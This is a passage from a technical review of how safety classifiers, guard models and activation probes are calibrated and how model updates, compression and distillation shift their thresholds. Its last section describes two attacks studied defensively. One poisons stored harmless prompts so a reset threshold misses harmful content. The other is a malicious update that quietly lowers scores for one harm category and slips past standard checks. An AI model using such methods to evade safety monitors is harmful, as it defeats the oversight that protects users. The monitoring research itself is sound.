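CalArena, which Berta and colleagues released in May 2026, is by far the largest of these comparisons. Each experiment pairs one trained classifier with one dataset. The software fits every calibration method on the classifier's validation predictions and evaluates it on the test predictions. The "nearly 2,000" experiments total 1,791, of which 1,159 have two classes. All but 41 use tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet), and the rest use images.

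The main ranking uses winrate, the share of other methods that a method beats on an experiment. One method beats another if its post-hoc improvement in the Brier score is larger, and the uncalibrated classifier is included as one of the methods. Platt scaling on logits, beta calibration and quadratic scaling had the best winrates, averaged over the three groups of two-class experiments. Quadratic scaling adds a squared logit term to Platt's formula, which the normal-distribution model requires when the two classes have different variances.

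Winrates ignore the size of a win, so the average improvements in the Brier score are worth seeing too. They are multiplied by 100 here:

| Method | Older tabular models | Newer tabular models | Image models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 0.25 | 3.21 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 0.14 | 2.81 |
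| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.08 |

Calibration barely helps on tabular data. Even the best method's 95% interval for improvement includes zero, and its winrate on the older models was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for no calibration. The image models gain roughly ten times as much. That group has only 13 experiments on three datasets, but the improvement from Platt scaling on logits is well above zero, at 3.39 ± 1.53.

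Platt scaling on raw probabilities performs clearly worst of these six. Berta and colleagues call the logit version more natural and don't analyse the gap, but the formula suggests an explanation. The probability version distorts scores that were already right. It also works poorly on a very overconfident classifier, whose probabilities are too close together for the fitted sigmoid to separate. Suppose the correct temperature is 4 and two groups of cases have logits of 5 and 10. Their true probabilities are 0.78 and 0.92, but their raw probabilities are 0.993 and 0.99995. A sigmoid fitted to those raw probabilities gives both groups about 0.85.

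ECE can miss this mistake because both groups land in one bin and the bin's average is right. On the image models, Platt scaling on probabilities even reduced ECE more than Platt scaling on logits did, by 3.6 points compared with 2.8, though with 13 experiments that order could be due to chance. CalArena took its probability version from scikit-learn, so anyone who calibrates stored probabilities with that library should convert them to logits first.

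Temperature scaling ranks below Platt scaling on logits in all three groups, presumably because it has no intercept. The gap is wider on the Kuiper metric, which, like Cutoff Calibration Error, measures the largest net error over any range of scores. For the older tabular models, Platt scaling improved the Kuiper metric by 0.35 points and temperature scaling by 0.01. The intervals are wide, but net error over a range of scores matters to a service with fixed thresholds.

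With more than two classes, the ranking of the methods depends on the number of classes. On 20 image experiments with several classes, temperature scaling improved the Brier score by 4.1 points and vector scaling by 4.8. Structured matrix scaling, which penalises the parameters of matrix scaling according to the amount of data and the number of classes, improved it most, by 5.2 points. Ordinary matrix scaling made the score 10.1 points worse, so Guo and colleagues' warning about it still holds. With 1,000 classes, temperature scaling beat both vector scaling and Platt scaling applied to one class at a time. For a moderation service with independent categories, however, the two-class results are the relevant ones.

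Berta and colleagues also confirmed that temperature scaling works equally well on stored probabilities and on logits. The Brier scores agreed to five decimal places, but CalArena's probabilities have about seven significant digits, so the result doesn't cover services that round theirs to fewer digits.

CalArena contains no language models, which Berta and colleagues list as future work. Most guard models are language models, and they have more in common with the overconfident image networks than with boosted trees. That is some reason to try Platt scaling on logits first, but the CalArena ranking is not a test of guard models.

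### Maps on changed data

CalArena fits and tests its maps on the same datasets. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 image classifiers for eight tasks and fitted calibration maps on images like those in the training set. They then tested the maps both on similar images and on images that differed from the training set. For example, the mammogram classifiers were trained on images from one model of scanner and tested on images from others. The classifiers for diabetic eye disease were trained on images from American patients and tested on images from Indian and French patients.

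Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the calibration images, about one for every ten real images, and labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to any class. Although the textures were unrelated to the tasks, maps fitted with them had lower error on changed data than the same maps fitted only on the original data. This held for all eight datasets, including medical scans. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more complex method, designed for changed data, that gives each image its own temperature.

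A small calculation suggests why this works. Suppose a two-class model has 95.3% confidence in every answer (a logit of 3) and is right 95.3% of the time. The team adds 100 textures to its 1,000 calibration images, and the model is equally confident about those. The textures count as half right, so accuracy on the calibration set drops to 91.1%. The fitted temperature rises from 1 to 1.29, which lowers the model's confidence to 91.1% as well. If accuracy at a new hospital is 88%, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 7.3 points to 3.1. At the old hospital, where there was no gap, the model is now underconfident by 4.1 points.

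Roschewitz and colleagues also found this trade-off. On several datasets, the maps that did best on changed images did noticeably worse on the original kind. The textures lower the model's confidence on all images, which helps if its accuracy is about to fall, but they give the map no information about the new hospital.

A moderation team that uses Platt scaling should be wary of adding unrelated texts to its calibration set. Suppose 10 of its 1,000 calibration messages are harmful, and it adds 100 unrelated texts with a target of 0.5 each. Because Platt scaling fits an intercept, the calibrated probabilities across all 1,100 texts must then add up to about 60 instead of 10. If the classifier scores the added texts much like ordinary harmless messages, most of the excess probability is assigned to messages that really are harmless. Temperature scaling can't cause this error because it has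 no intercept.

Other remedies had more mixed results. Label smoothing and entropy regularisation, which discourage extreme confidence during training, together gave the best probabilities on changed data before post-hoc calibration and halved the ECE on two datasets. After post-hoc calibration, no training method was consistently better than the standard one. Classifiers that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated throughout, and a comparison by size indicated that pretraining was the reason. An add-on that adjusts the temperature according to how unusual an image is for the network helped on some datasets and hurt on others.

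Averaging the predictions of three classifiers also improved calibration. On changed data, the best approach for these ensembles was to fit an ordinary temperature to each classifier and then average the predictions. Unlike with single classifiers, adding textures often made calibration worse, probably because averaging already lowers confidence where the classifiers disagree, and textures then lower it too far. A calibration method that works for one guard model may therefore not work for an average of two.

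### A temperature borrowed from another benchmark

Liu and colleagues found the same problem with text. They tested nine open guard models on twelve benchmarks, some of users' prompts and others of chatbots' replies. On prompts, the average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On replies, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for one of the HarmBench classifiers. A model that classified well could still be poorly calibrated. On prompts written to get around safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

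Calibration error also depended on which chatbot wrote the text. Liu and colleagues grouped replies to adversarial prompts by which of ten chatbots had produced them. The first Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on one chatbot's replies and 49.4% on another's. Some of that spread must be noise, since the subsets are small, but a service that replaces its chatbot should probably recheck its guard model's calibration even if the guard hasn't changed.

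To test temperature scaling, they fitted one temperature per guard on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous and dangerous ones that resemble them. They used that temperature on all the other benchmarks, on the grounds that most of these have no calibration data of their own. Their averages for prompts include XSTest itself, which flatters the method. Separating it out gives these ECEs, in percent:

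| Guard model | XSTest, raw | XSTest, scaled | Other six prompt sets, raw | Other six, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 20.5 | 9.4 | 29.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 24.7 | 24.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.9 | 11.5 | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 23.5 | 18.7 | 22.6 | 23.5 |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 18.6 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 23.5 |
| WildGuard | 5.0 | 4.2 | 16.0 | 15.6 |

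All six guards improved on the benchmark that supplied the temperature. On the other benchmarks, three got slightly better and three slightly worse, none by more than one point. Results were somewhat better for replies, where the borrowed temperature lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine guards by between 0.5 and 3.3 points but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. Liu and colleagues take the results as support for temperature scaling, particularly on replies, but the improvements look too small to rely on for any service that acts on fixed thresholds.

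The same experiment included contextual calibration, which needs no labeled data. This method feeds the guard a blank input, records the probability of each label, then divides all later probabilities by those values and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two labels, this is equivalent to Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept taken from the blank input. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method adds 5.3 to every logit. A prompt that WildGuard scored 0.05 ends up at 0.91, and the chat service would block it.

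Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts for every guard except WildGuard, and Liu and colleagues recommend it when there is no validation set. But its effect varied by benchmark. Llama Guard 2's ECE fell from 30.3% to 14.8% on HarmBench's prompts and rose from 13.7% to 39.4% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. HarmBench's prompts are harmful requests, so a guard that called everything unsafe with complete confidence would have an ECE of zero on them. A shift towards "unsafe" therefore looks like better calibration there, even if it makes calibration worse on ordinary messages.

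A calibration method that uses only the classifier's score cannot correct some errors. Liu and colleagues replaced chatbots' replies with a blank and instructed the Llama Guard models to classify only the reply. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank an average 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt and 16% after an unsafe one. Its score for a reply depended partly on the prompt, so the same score can mean different things after different prompts.

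### Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026) reported much larger gains from a single temperature. The benchmark contains 198 to 200 items from each of seven safety datasets, about half of them harmful, and each model decides whether to flag each item. Hu tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models, but fitted temperatures only for the general-purpose ones. Hu fitted each temperature on a random half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, repeating this over 20 random splits.

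| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Error rate, no review | Error rate, least confident half reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
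| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

The temperatures are very high. At a temperature of 9.0, a raw probability of 0.999 becomes 0.68, and the chat service could allow a message without review only if the message's raw logit were below −26.5. The ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model.

These results conflict less with the guard-model results than they might appear to, because Hu fitted and tested on the same mixture of datasets, while Liu and colleagues fitted on one dataset and tested on others. The models also differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but other guard-model results support the same explanation. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a single temperature cut the ECE of a guard for text and images from 4.3% to 1.5%. How well calibration works appears to depend heavily on whether the calibration messages resemble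 the ones the guard will see.

Llama-3.1-8B still had the largest error, perhaps because it flagged too many items. It flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed only 8% of the harmful ones, so its flags were right about 52% of the time. Temperature scaling can make these flags less confident but can't change any of them to "safe". OLMo-2-7B had the opposite problem, missing 54% of harmful items. It was right about 82% of the time when it flagged an item and about 62% when it didn't. Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to both groups, and an ECE based on the chosen label's confidence can average out the difference. An obvious next experiment is to fit an intercept as well, using Hu's published scores.

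The last two columns of the table show how much human review could help. Hu removed the half of the items on which each model was least confident and measured the error rate on the rest. For every model, this rate was 7 to 14 points lower than after removing half at random. For Qwen2.5-32B, the removed half contained 84% of the model's errors. For OLMo-2-7B it contained 62%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, even though OLMo's raw ECE was among the lowest. Temperature scaling does not change these results, because it leaves the order of the confidences unchanged.

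No people reviewed messages in this test, so the figures measure how well each model's confidence identifies its own mistakes. Few services could have people read half of all messages, but sending only a fifth to review still reduced Qwen2.5-7B's error rate from 20.5% to 13.7%.

Hu also asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six models, the stated numbers were better calibrated than the raw probabilities but worse at separating errors from correct answers. They are a reasonable substitute when a provider hides the probabilities, although a ten-point scale allows few thresholds.

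The four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models and were better calibrated on average. However, two of them missed many harmful items: Llama Guard 3 let through 34.5% and ShieldGemma 50.2%. ShieldGemma missed so many partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm, and calibration can't add the missing kinds.

The main reason not to copy Hu's temperatures into a product is that the data were balanced. About 77% of Gemma-2-9B's flags were correct on these data, but only 3% would be correct if the error rates stayed the same and 1% of cases were positive.

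The same problem affects Hu's comparison of expected losses. When 1% of content is harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest expected loss of the six, about 0.15 per message. Allowing everything would give an expected loss of 0.10, so none of the six is worth running on that traffic at its default threshold. A service would have to change the threshold to learn whether any of them is.

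### Cascades and learned escalation

Escalating to a stronger model is cheaper than escalating to a person. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, also from 2026, tests cascades in which a small guard model handles every input and passes the uncertain ones to a larger guard. It covers 18 guard models from four families on ten benchmarks. Before calibration, the models' ECE ranged from 6% to 28%. Isotonic regression, Platt scaling and temperature scaling brought it below 2.5% in most cases. A cascade from a 2-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one came within one percentage point of the larger model's accuracy and cost 55% less to run.

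If compute is proportional to size, the small model uses a quarter as much as the large one. A total of 45% therefore means that the large model runs on about one input in five. The saving is useful, but it may not be due to calibration. With a single small guard, a raw-score threshold that defers the same fifth of inputs would save just as much.

Some evidence suggests that better-calibrated confidence makes a threshold more dependable on new data. *UniGuard* (2026) compares two versions of a small guard model, one trained with an extra penalty for miscalibration. For each version, the developers used development data to choose a confidence threshold that would let the guard decide at least 80% of cases itself. On three other benchmarks, the version with the penalty decided about three-quarters of cases, while the other decided only about two-fifths. The penalty changed the model itself,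 so a calibration map fitted after training might not have the same effect. The result also shows how accuracy on accepted cases can mislead, since a guard that accepts only easy cases will look accurate.

Some guards produce scores that leave almost nothing to calibrate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning had already settled the verdict by the time the guard gave it, and 99.8% of the scores were 0 or 1. With false positives limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A cascade using this guard would need some other signal of uncertainty.

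Bachar, Levi and colleagues combine several such signals in *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026). As Hu describes it, they train a second model to decide when a person should take over, using the first model's probabilities, their spread and the model's stated confidence, and accounting for the cost of review. Unlike calibration, this can change the order in which cases go to review, because the second model uses more than one number. It needs labelled examples of the first model's mistakes, but these are scarcest for the rare harms.

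### Common findings and missing tests

The clearest finding across the experiments is that calibration can't make up for poor ranking. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) also reaches this conclusion, by studying a gate that decides, before a resource-intensive model runs, whether a simpler one can safely take the case. The share of cases the simpler model could handle depended mainly on how well the gate ranked them, and much less on the gate's calibration. The safety guarantee held without recalibration, but the paper still recommends recalibrating because doing so kept the violation rate closer to the target in small samples.

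Studies agree less about which calibration map is best. CalArena favours Platt scaling on logits for two classes, while the guard-model studies mostly use temperature scaling, often because it is simple. Because temperature scaling has no intercept, which affects models like Llama-3.1-8B, a moderation team with a few hundred harmful examples has good reason to fit both and compare them on messages not used for fitting.

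None of these studies reports calibration on traffic where harm is as rare as the 0.05% that OpenAI estimated for messages about suicide. Measuring it is difficult because, at that rate, a random sample would need 400,000 labelled messages to include 200 harmful ones. The published ECEs therefore provide little information about calibration at scores near 0.05, where the chat service decides whether a person should review a message.

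The studies also don't test whether a fitted calibration map stays accurate for a new version of the classifier. Even changing the prompt can make a map inaccurate. When Hu reworded the prompt without changing the model, Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 49%.

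## How a model update changes calibration

A calibration map describes how one model's scores relate to the share of harmful messages. After a model update, the service can keep applying the stored slope, intercept or temperature without an error, because the formula accepts any logit. The output still lies between 0 and 1, but it may be a poor estimate of the risk, even if the new model is just as accurate and users write the same messages.

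### A stale temperature

Suppose the chat service's model needs a temperature of 2, and the service keeps that temperature after an update. The new model is more overconfident and needs a temperature of 3. A message with a true probability of 0.10 has a calibrated logit of −2.20, so the new model's raw logit is three times that, −6.59. Dividing by the old temperature of 2 gives −3.30, which corresponds to a probability of 0.036. The service therefore allows the message, with an expected loss of 2, when the loss from a review would have been 1.

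If the new model needs no correction, a message with a true probability of 0.03 has a raw logit of −3.48. The old temperature halves this to −1.74, which corresponds to a probability of 0.15. The service therefore reviews the message at a cost of 1, although allowing it would have cost 0.60 on average.

With the first error, the service wrongly allows every message with a true probability between 0.05 and 0.123, and wrongly blocks every message between 0.81 and 0.90. With the second, it reviews messages with true probabilities as low as 0.0028 and as high as 0.988. The second error is probably easier to notice, because low-risk messages are so common that the review queue would grow immediately. The first shortens the queue, which a team could mistake for an improvement.

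Accuracy doesn't reveal either problem. Changing a two-class model's temperature doesn't change its decisions at a 0.5 threshold or how it ranks cases, so accuracy and AUROC stay the same.

The mismatch can be much larger if the replacement comes from another model family. Hu's fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. If a team replaced OLMo-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B but kept the temperature of 2.7, a message whose calibrated probability should be 0.10 would get 0.0007.

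### Other changes in the scores

An update can also shift every logit by a constant. If the new logits are 1 too high after the stored map, a message with a true probability of 0.03 scores 0.078 and goes to review, while one with a true probability of 0.80 scores 0.92 and gets blocked. Correcting this takes a new intercept. The shift, too, can differ greatly between models. Hu measured an ECE of 0.730 for Llama-3.1-8B on harmless items and 0.030 on harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B showed the reverse pattern. An intercept fitted to one of them would probably move the other's scores in the wrong direction.

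Changes in ranking are more complicated, and even an improvement can make the old map wrong. Suppose half of the messages are harmful, and the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The old model's mean score is 0 for harmless messages and 2 for harmful ones. The new model separates the classes better, with means of 0 and 3, and its AUROC is 0.98 instead of 0.92. The correct log-odds, given by the formula behind Platt scaling, change from 2f − 2 to 3f − 4.5, where f is the score. A message with a score of 0 now has a true probability of 0.011, but the old map still gives 0.119, so the service pays for a review it doesn't need.

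Some classifiers read another model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes while processing a text. Updating that other model can change the scores even if the classifier stays the same. A linear classifier of this kind computes

s = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations and w and b are fixed. If an update adds the same vector d to every h, all scores shift by w · d. If it stretches the activations in the direction of w, the scores spread out. A rotation can change the ranking, because w then picks out a different mixture of features.

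Experiments on post-training, compression and distillation mostly measure calibration directly, by comparing probabilities with outcomes. The studies of frozen probes and language-model judges below examine thresholds, scores and changes in decisions, but don't test whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance.

### Post-training and fine-tuning

Developers usually train a base language model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Post-training tends to make a model overconfident. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that base models were generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions on multiple-choice questions. On medical exam questions, the ECE of 12 post-trained models averaged 31.9%, ranging from 20.6% to 50.4%. Seven models averaged 26.4% on mathematics questions. A service that kept a base model's temperature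 after moving to the post-trained version would probably be in the first stale-temperature case.

SupportCal is meant to correct this without labels. It sets the temperature so that the post-trained model's probabilities are as close as possible to the base model's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

This works best when the two models choose the same answer. When they disagree, the base model puts more probability on an answer that the post-trained model ranked lower. A temperature can't reorder the answers, so it can only reduce the mismatch by making their probabilities more equal, and too many such questions can make the post-trained model underconfident. An earlier method therefore excluded every question on which the models disagreed. That discards a lot of data, since the median disagreement rate in a wider set of models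 was 28.9% on the medical questions and 46.7% on the mathematics questions.

Luo and colleagues keep these questions but give them less weight. They divide the base model's probability for the post-trained model's answer by its probability for its own top answer, then multiply this ratio by its average across other base models. If the base model gives 0.30 to the post-trained model's answer and 0.40 to its own, the ratio is 0.75. If the other base models average 0.60, the question gets a weight of 0.45, compared with 1 for a question on which the models agree.

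The average ECE was 5.1% on the medical questions and 5.7% on the mathematics questions, down from 6.7% and 7.8% with the earlier method. However, the fit fails completely if the average of the post-trained model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is below their unweighted average. The best temperature is then infinite, and every answer gets the same probability.

These are big improvements for a method that uses no labels, but an average error of 5 percentage points is too large to trust at a review threshold of 0.05. Luo and colleagues didn't compare SupportCal with a temperature fitted on labelled questions, so it's unclear how much accuracy a team loses by skipping the labelling. The method also needs a base model that is well calibrated for the task. That seems less likely when a guard model applies a detailed safety policy, which its base model may never have seen,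 than when a model answers exam questions.

In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures using labels for four models trained on human preferences. When the questions used for fitting came from the same benchmark as the test questions, temperature scaling reduced the ECE to between 2.2% and 5.9%. Fitting on a general instruction dataset instead raised one model's ECE from 17.8% to 25.1%. As with guard models, the right temperature depends on the data as well as the model version, so a team can't look it up for a new version.

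In the same experiments, fine-tuning the four models on the benchmark, with a penalty meant to discourage overconfidence, raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 points. But Jin and colleagues report that calibration got worse, with an ECE between 21% and 27% afterward. Their own training method transferred better to new data, but it lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%. It also changes the model's weights, so a team that uses it to repair calibration has updated the model again and can't assume that its old calibration map still works.

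Fine-tuning can also improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains guard models to give consistent scores to paraphrases of the same text, and reports significant improvements in their calibration as well. This helps a team that uses the raw scores, but a team that keeps its old temperature could end up in the second stale-temperature case, correcting overconfidence that the update has already reduced.

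The fine-tuning method also affects calibration. In *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?*, Singha, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on data spread across many clients. On one set of photographs, the ECE was 4.9% when they trained only the words of the prompt and 3.0% when they trained small modules inside the network. Two updates of the same model for the same task may therefore need different calibration maps.

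### Compression

Quantization compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Accuracy often hardly changes, so teams may regard it as a purely technical change. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested how quantization affects calibration in eight models with fewer than two billion parameters. They compared each 16-bit original with its 8-bit and 4-bit versions on the same questions from five datasets, which gives 80 changes in ECE.

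Most of the changes were small. Only 11 of the 80 cases had a 95% interval that excluded zero, when about 4 would do so by chance. Of these, 6 were improvements and 5 were losses. The data ruled out a change of more than 2 percentage points in 48 cases and more than 3 points in 68.

The largest exception was SmolLM2-135M on a set of yes/no questions, where 4-bit quantization raised the ECE by 15.4 points. The correct answer was "yes" for 62% of the questions. The original model answered "yes" 58% of the time, but the compressed one did so only 19% of the time. Abbas and colleagues estimated a constant on half of the questions and added it to the compressed model's logits on the other half, which brought the ECE to 3.1 points below the original model's. For Llama-3.2-1B, the second-largest exception, the same correction turned an increase of 3.7 points into a decrease of 0.8.

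Both losses were therefore mostly shifts in the offset. For a two-class guard model, this is a good reason to refit the intercept after compression, even if the spread of the logits seems unchanged. Recentring made SmolLM2-135M's probabilities more reasonable but did not make it a useful classifier, because the model could barely distinguish the two answers, with an AUROC of 0.52 before compression and 0.55 afterwards.

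A similar shift can occur in models that answer by choosing a lettered option. Abbas and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization significantly changed how often all eight models they tested chose the first option across four sets of multiple-choice questions, by up to 11 percentage points. The rate rose in five models and fell in three, so there is no standard correction. A guard prompt that lists "safe" and "unsafe" as options could have the same problem, although they did not test guard models.

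Changing which questions the software processed together in a batch also changed between 0.8% and 6.4% of the 8-bit versions' answers, compared with at most 0.6% for the 16-bit originals. In two of six models, this changed more answers than quantization itself had. The cause was the rounding of activations to 8 bits, which the 4-bit method doesn't do. This makes it harder to detect an update using stored messages, because an 8-bit model may score the same message differently even when nobody has changed the model. Running the old version twice, with the messages in different batches, would show how much variation to expect.

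These results cover two quantization methods in small models. Studies of other methods and larger models also disagree about whether quantization improves or worsens calibration. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites Proskurina and colleagues, who found that GPTQ, a 4-bit method, raised calibration error and particularly affected cases where the original model was already uncertain. For a moderation service, many of those cases would be in the review range. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found mixed results for Llama-2-7B, little change or some improvement for Phi-2, and a tendency towards better calibration in Mistral models.

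Extreme compression can improve a model's ECE even as its accuracy collapses. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) measured how much factual knowledge models lost after compression, and found that the biggest reductions in ECE came from models whose accuracy and confidence had both fallen to almost zero. A model that is always wrong and gives every answer a confidence of 0 has an ECE of exactly 0. Any comparison of ECE before and after compression should therefore include accuracy or AUROC.

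### Distillation

Distillation replaces a large model, the teacher, with a smaller student trained to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. If the student copied every logit exactly, the teacher's calibration map would work for it too. In practice the student only approximates the teacher, and *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) reports that a student can match the teacher's accuracy without matching its calibration.

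One reason a student model can be overconfident is that its teacher's confidence may be easier to copy than its accuracy. Suppose the teacher is right 95% of the time, with an average confidence of 95%. If the student has the same average confidence but is right only 88% of the time, it is overconfident by 7 percentage points, although the teacher was calibrated on average.

In distillation, an overconfident teacher makes the student's calibration worse. Developers often apply a temperature to the teacher's probabilities before using them as training targets, but *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) argues that they can still be too sharp, and that the student then learns the teacher's confident mistakes.

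The temperature used in training can also lead to a double correction. Suppose the teacher needs a temperature of 2, and the developers train the student to reproduce the corrected probabilities. A student that learns them well already produces logits half the size of the teacher's. If the service then applies the teacher's temperature to the student, it halves the logits again. This is the second stale-temperature case, in which messages with a 3% risk go to review as if their risk were 15%.

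### Frozen probes on an updated model

Guardrail probes are small classifiers that read a language model's activations to detect harmful prompts. They add little computation because the model already computes the activations, but they depend on a model that someone else may update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured what happens to an unchanged probe after a model update.

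A linear probe was trained on each original model, using 3,200 harmful and harmless prompts, and its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The updated model then replaced the original, while the probe's weights and threshold stayed the same. The test covered 16 public updates of open models with up to nine billion parameters. Two of the updates were tested on two datasets, making 18 comparisons. Each comparison averages five probes and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts to reduce the influence of chance.

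The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In the other seven it stayed within those limits. Four examples show the range:

| Update | False-positive rate, multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
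| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2%, 74.1% | 0.978, 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's factor is slightly larger than the ratio of these averages because it averages the ratios from the random splits.) On a million harmless prompts, that is an increase from about 10,000 false alarms to about 151,000. The last row is more dangerous because the probe missed almost two-thirds of harmful prompts after the update. It also raised fewer false alarms than before, so a team that tracked only complaints about wrongly blocked messages would probably think the probe had improved.

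AUROC changed by at most 0.006 across the 18 comparisons. It stays the same if the scores of harmful and harmless prompts move together, which is roughly what happened. In all ten comparisons with many more false positives, the probe also caught more harmful prompts.

A normal distribution shows how a modest shift can have a large effect at a strict threshold. If harmless scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Raising all the scores by half a standard deviation increases the rate to 3.4%. If their spread also grows by 20%, the rate reaches 6.4%. At a threshold that flagged 5%, the shift alone would raise the rate to 12.6%, which is a larger increase in percentage points but a smaller factor. Shire and Kim found the same pattern, with the rate at least doubling in five comparisons instead of ten when the target was 5%.

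The study also tested whether the mean and spread of the harmless scores were enough to explain the changes. In its second phase, which covered nine of the updates, it registered a prediction based on both before scoring the prompts. This prediction came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of 63 tests across different layers of the models. A prediction based only on the shift in the mean was that close in 73.0%. In the 22 tests where the rate really moved, the prediction using both was that close in 77.3% and the one using only the mean in 40.9%, so the change in spread matters too.

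The training data also affected the size of the shift. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model separately on general instructions and on safety data. After 25 training steps, the safety data had moved the average activation for harmless prompts by about 2.1 units in the probe's direction, compared with less than 0.1 for the general data. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate was 21 times the target with the safety data and 1.6 times with the general data. Shire and Kim's suggested interpretation is that safety training makes harmless prompts look more harmful to the probe. More training did not cause more damage, so the number of training steps is a poor guide to whether an update is safe to ignore.

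It is less clear which kinds of public update cause the most trouble. In the first phase, eight of the nine comparisons missed the target, mostly after a change from a base model to a post-trained one. In the second phase, which mostly compared successive post-trained versions, only three of nine missed it. But the prompt format also differed between the phases, and some second-phase updates changed it along with the weights, so the difference in results can't be attributed to post-training alone.

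*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) had examined how updates affect ranking. Quantization caused a large drop in AUROC, of at least 0.05, in only 1.5% of tests, but fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model, caused one in 43.3%. Shire and Kim's results show that an update can pass this kind of test and still disrupt the threshold. None of their own 18 comparisons counted as damaged under that paper's criteria.

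### Resetting the threshold

Shire and Kim's simplest repair was to run 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine comparisons of the first phase, this returned the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. The repair needs no new labels, because the team already knows the stored prompts are harmless.

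The reset doesn't always restore the old detection rate. For the base-to-instruct Mistral update in the table, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. The update had made the ranking slightly worse among the highest-scoring prompts, which barely changed the overall AUROC. In most of the other comparisons, detection stayed about the same or improved.

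The same stored prompts can also show whether a reset is necessary. Counting how many score above the old threshold before and after the update identified 93.6% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC identified 1.9%. Counting also correctly left 88.6% of the other cases unflagged. A more elaborate check based on the mean and spread did about as well, so a service has little reason to prefer it.

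The stored prompts need protection from tampering. A 1% target on 1,000 prompts allows ten of them above the threshold. If an attacker slips in ten harmful prompts with very high scores, they fill all ten places, and the new threshold is set above every harmless prompt's score. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

A check on stored harmless prompts can also miss damage to a single category. Shire and Kim built malicious updates that lowered the scores for one kind of harm and left everything else nearly unchanged. For one of the three categories they tried, three of five attempts passed both the AUROC rule and the check on harmless scores. Testing small sets of labelled harmful prompts from each category (47 to 99 prompts each) caught all three. They added that test after seeing the attacks, and no attacker tried to evade it.

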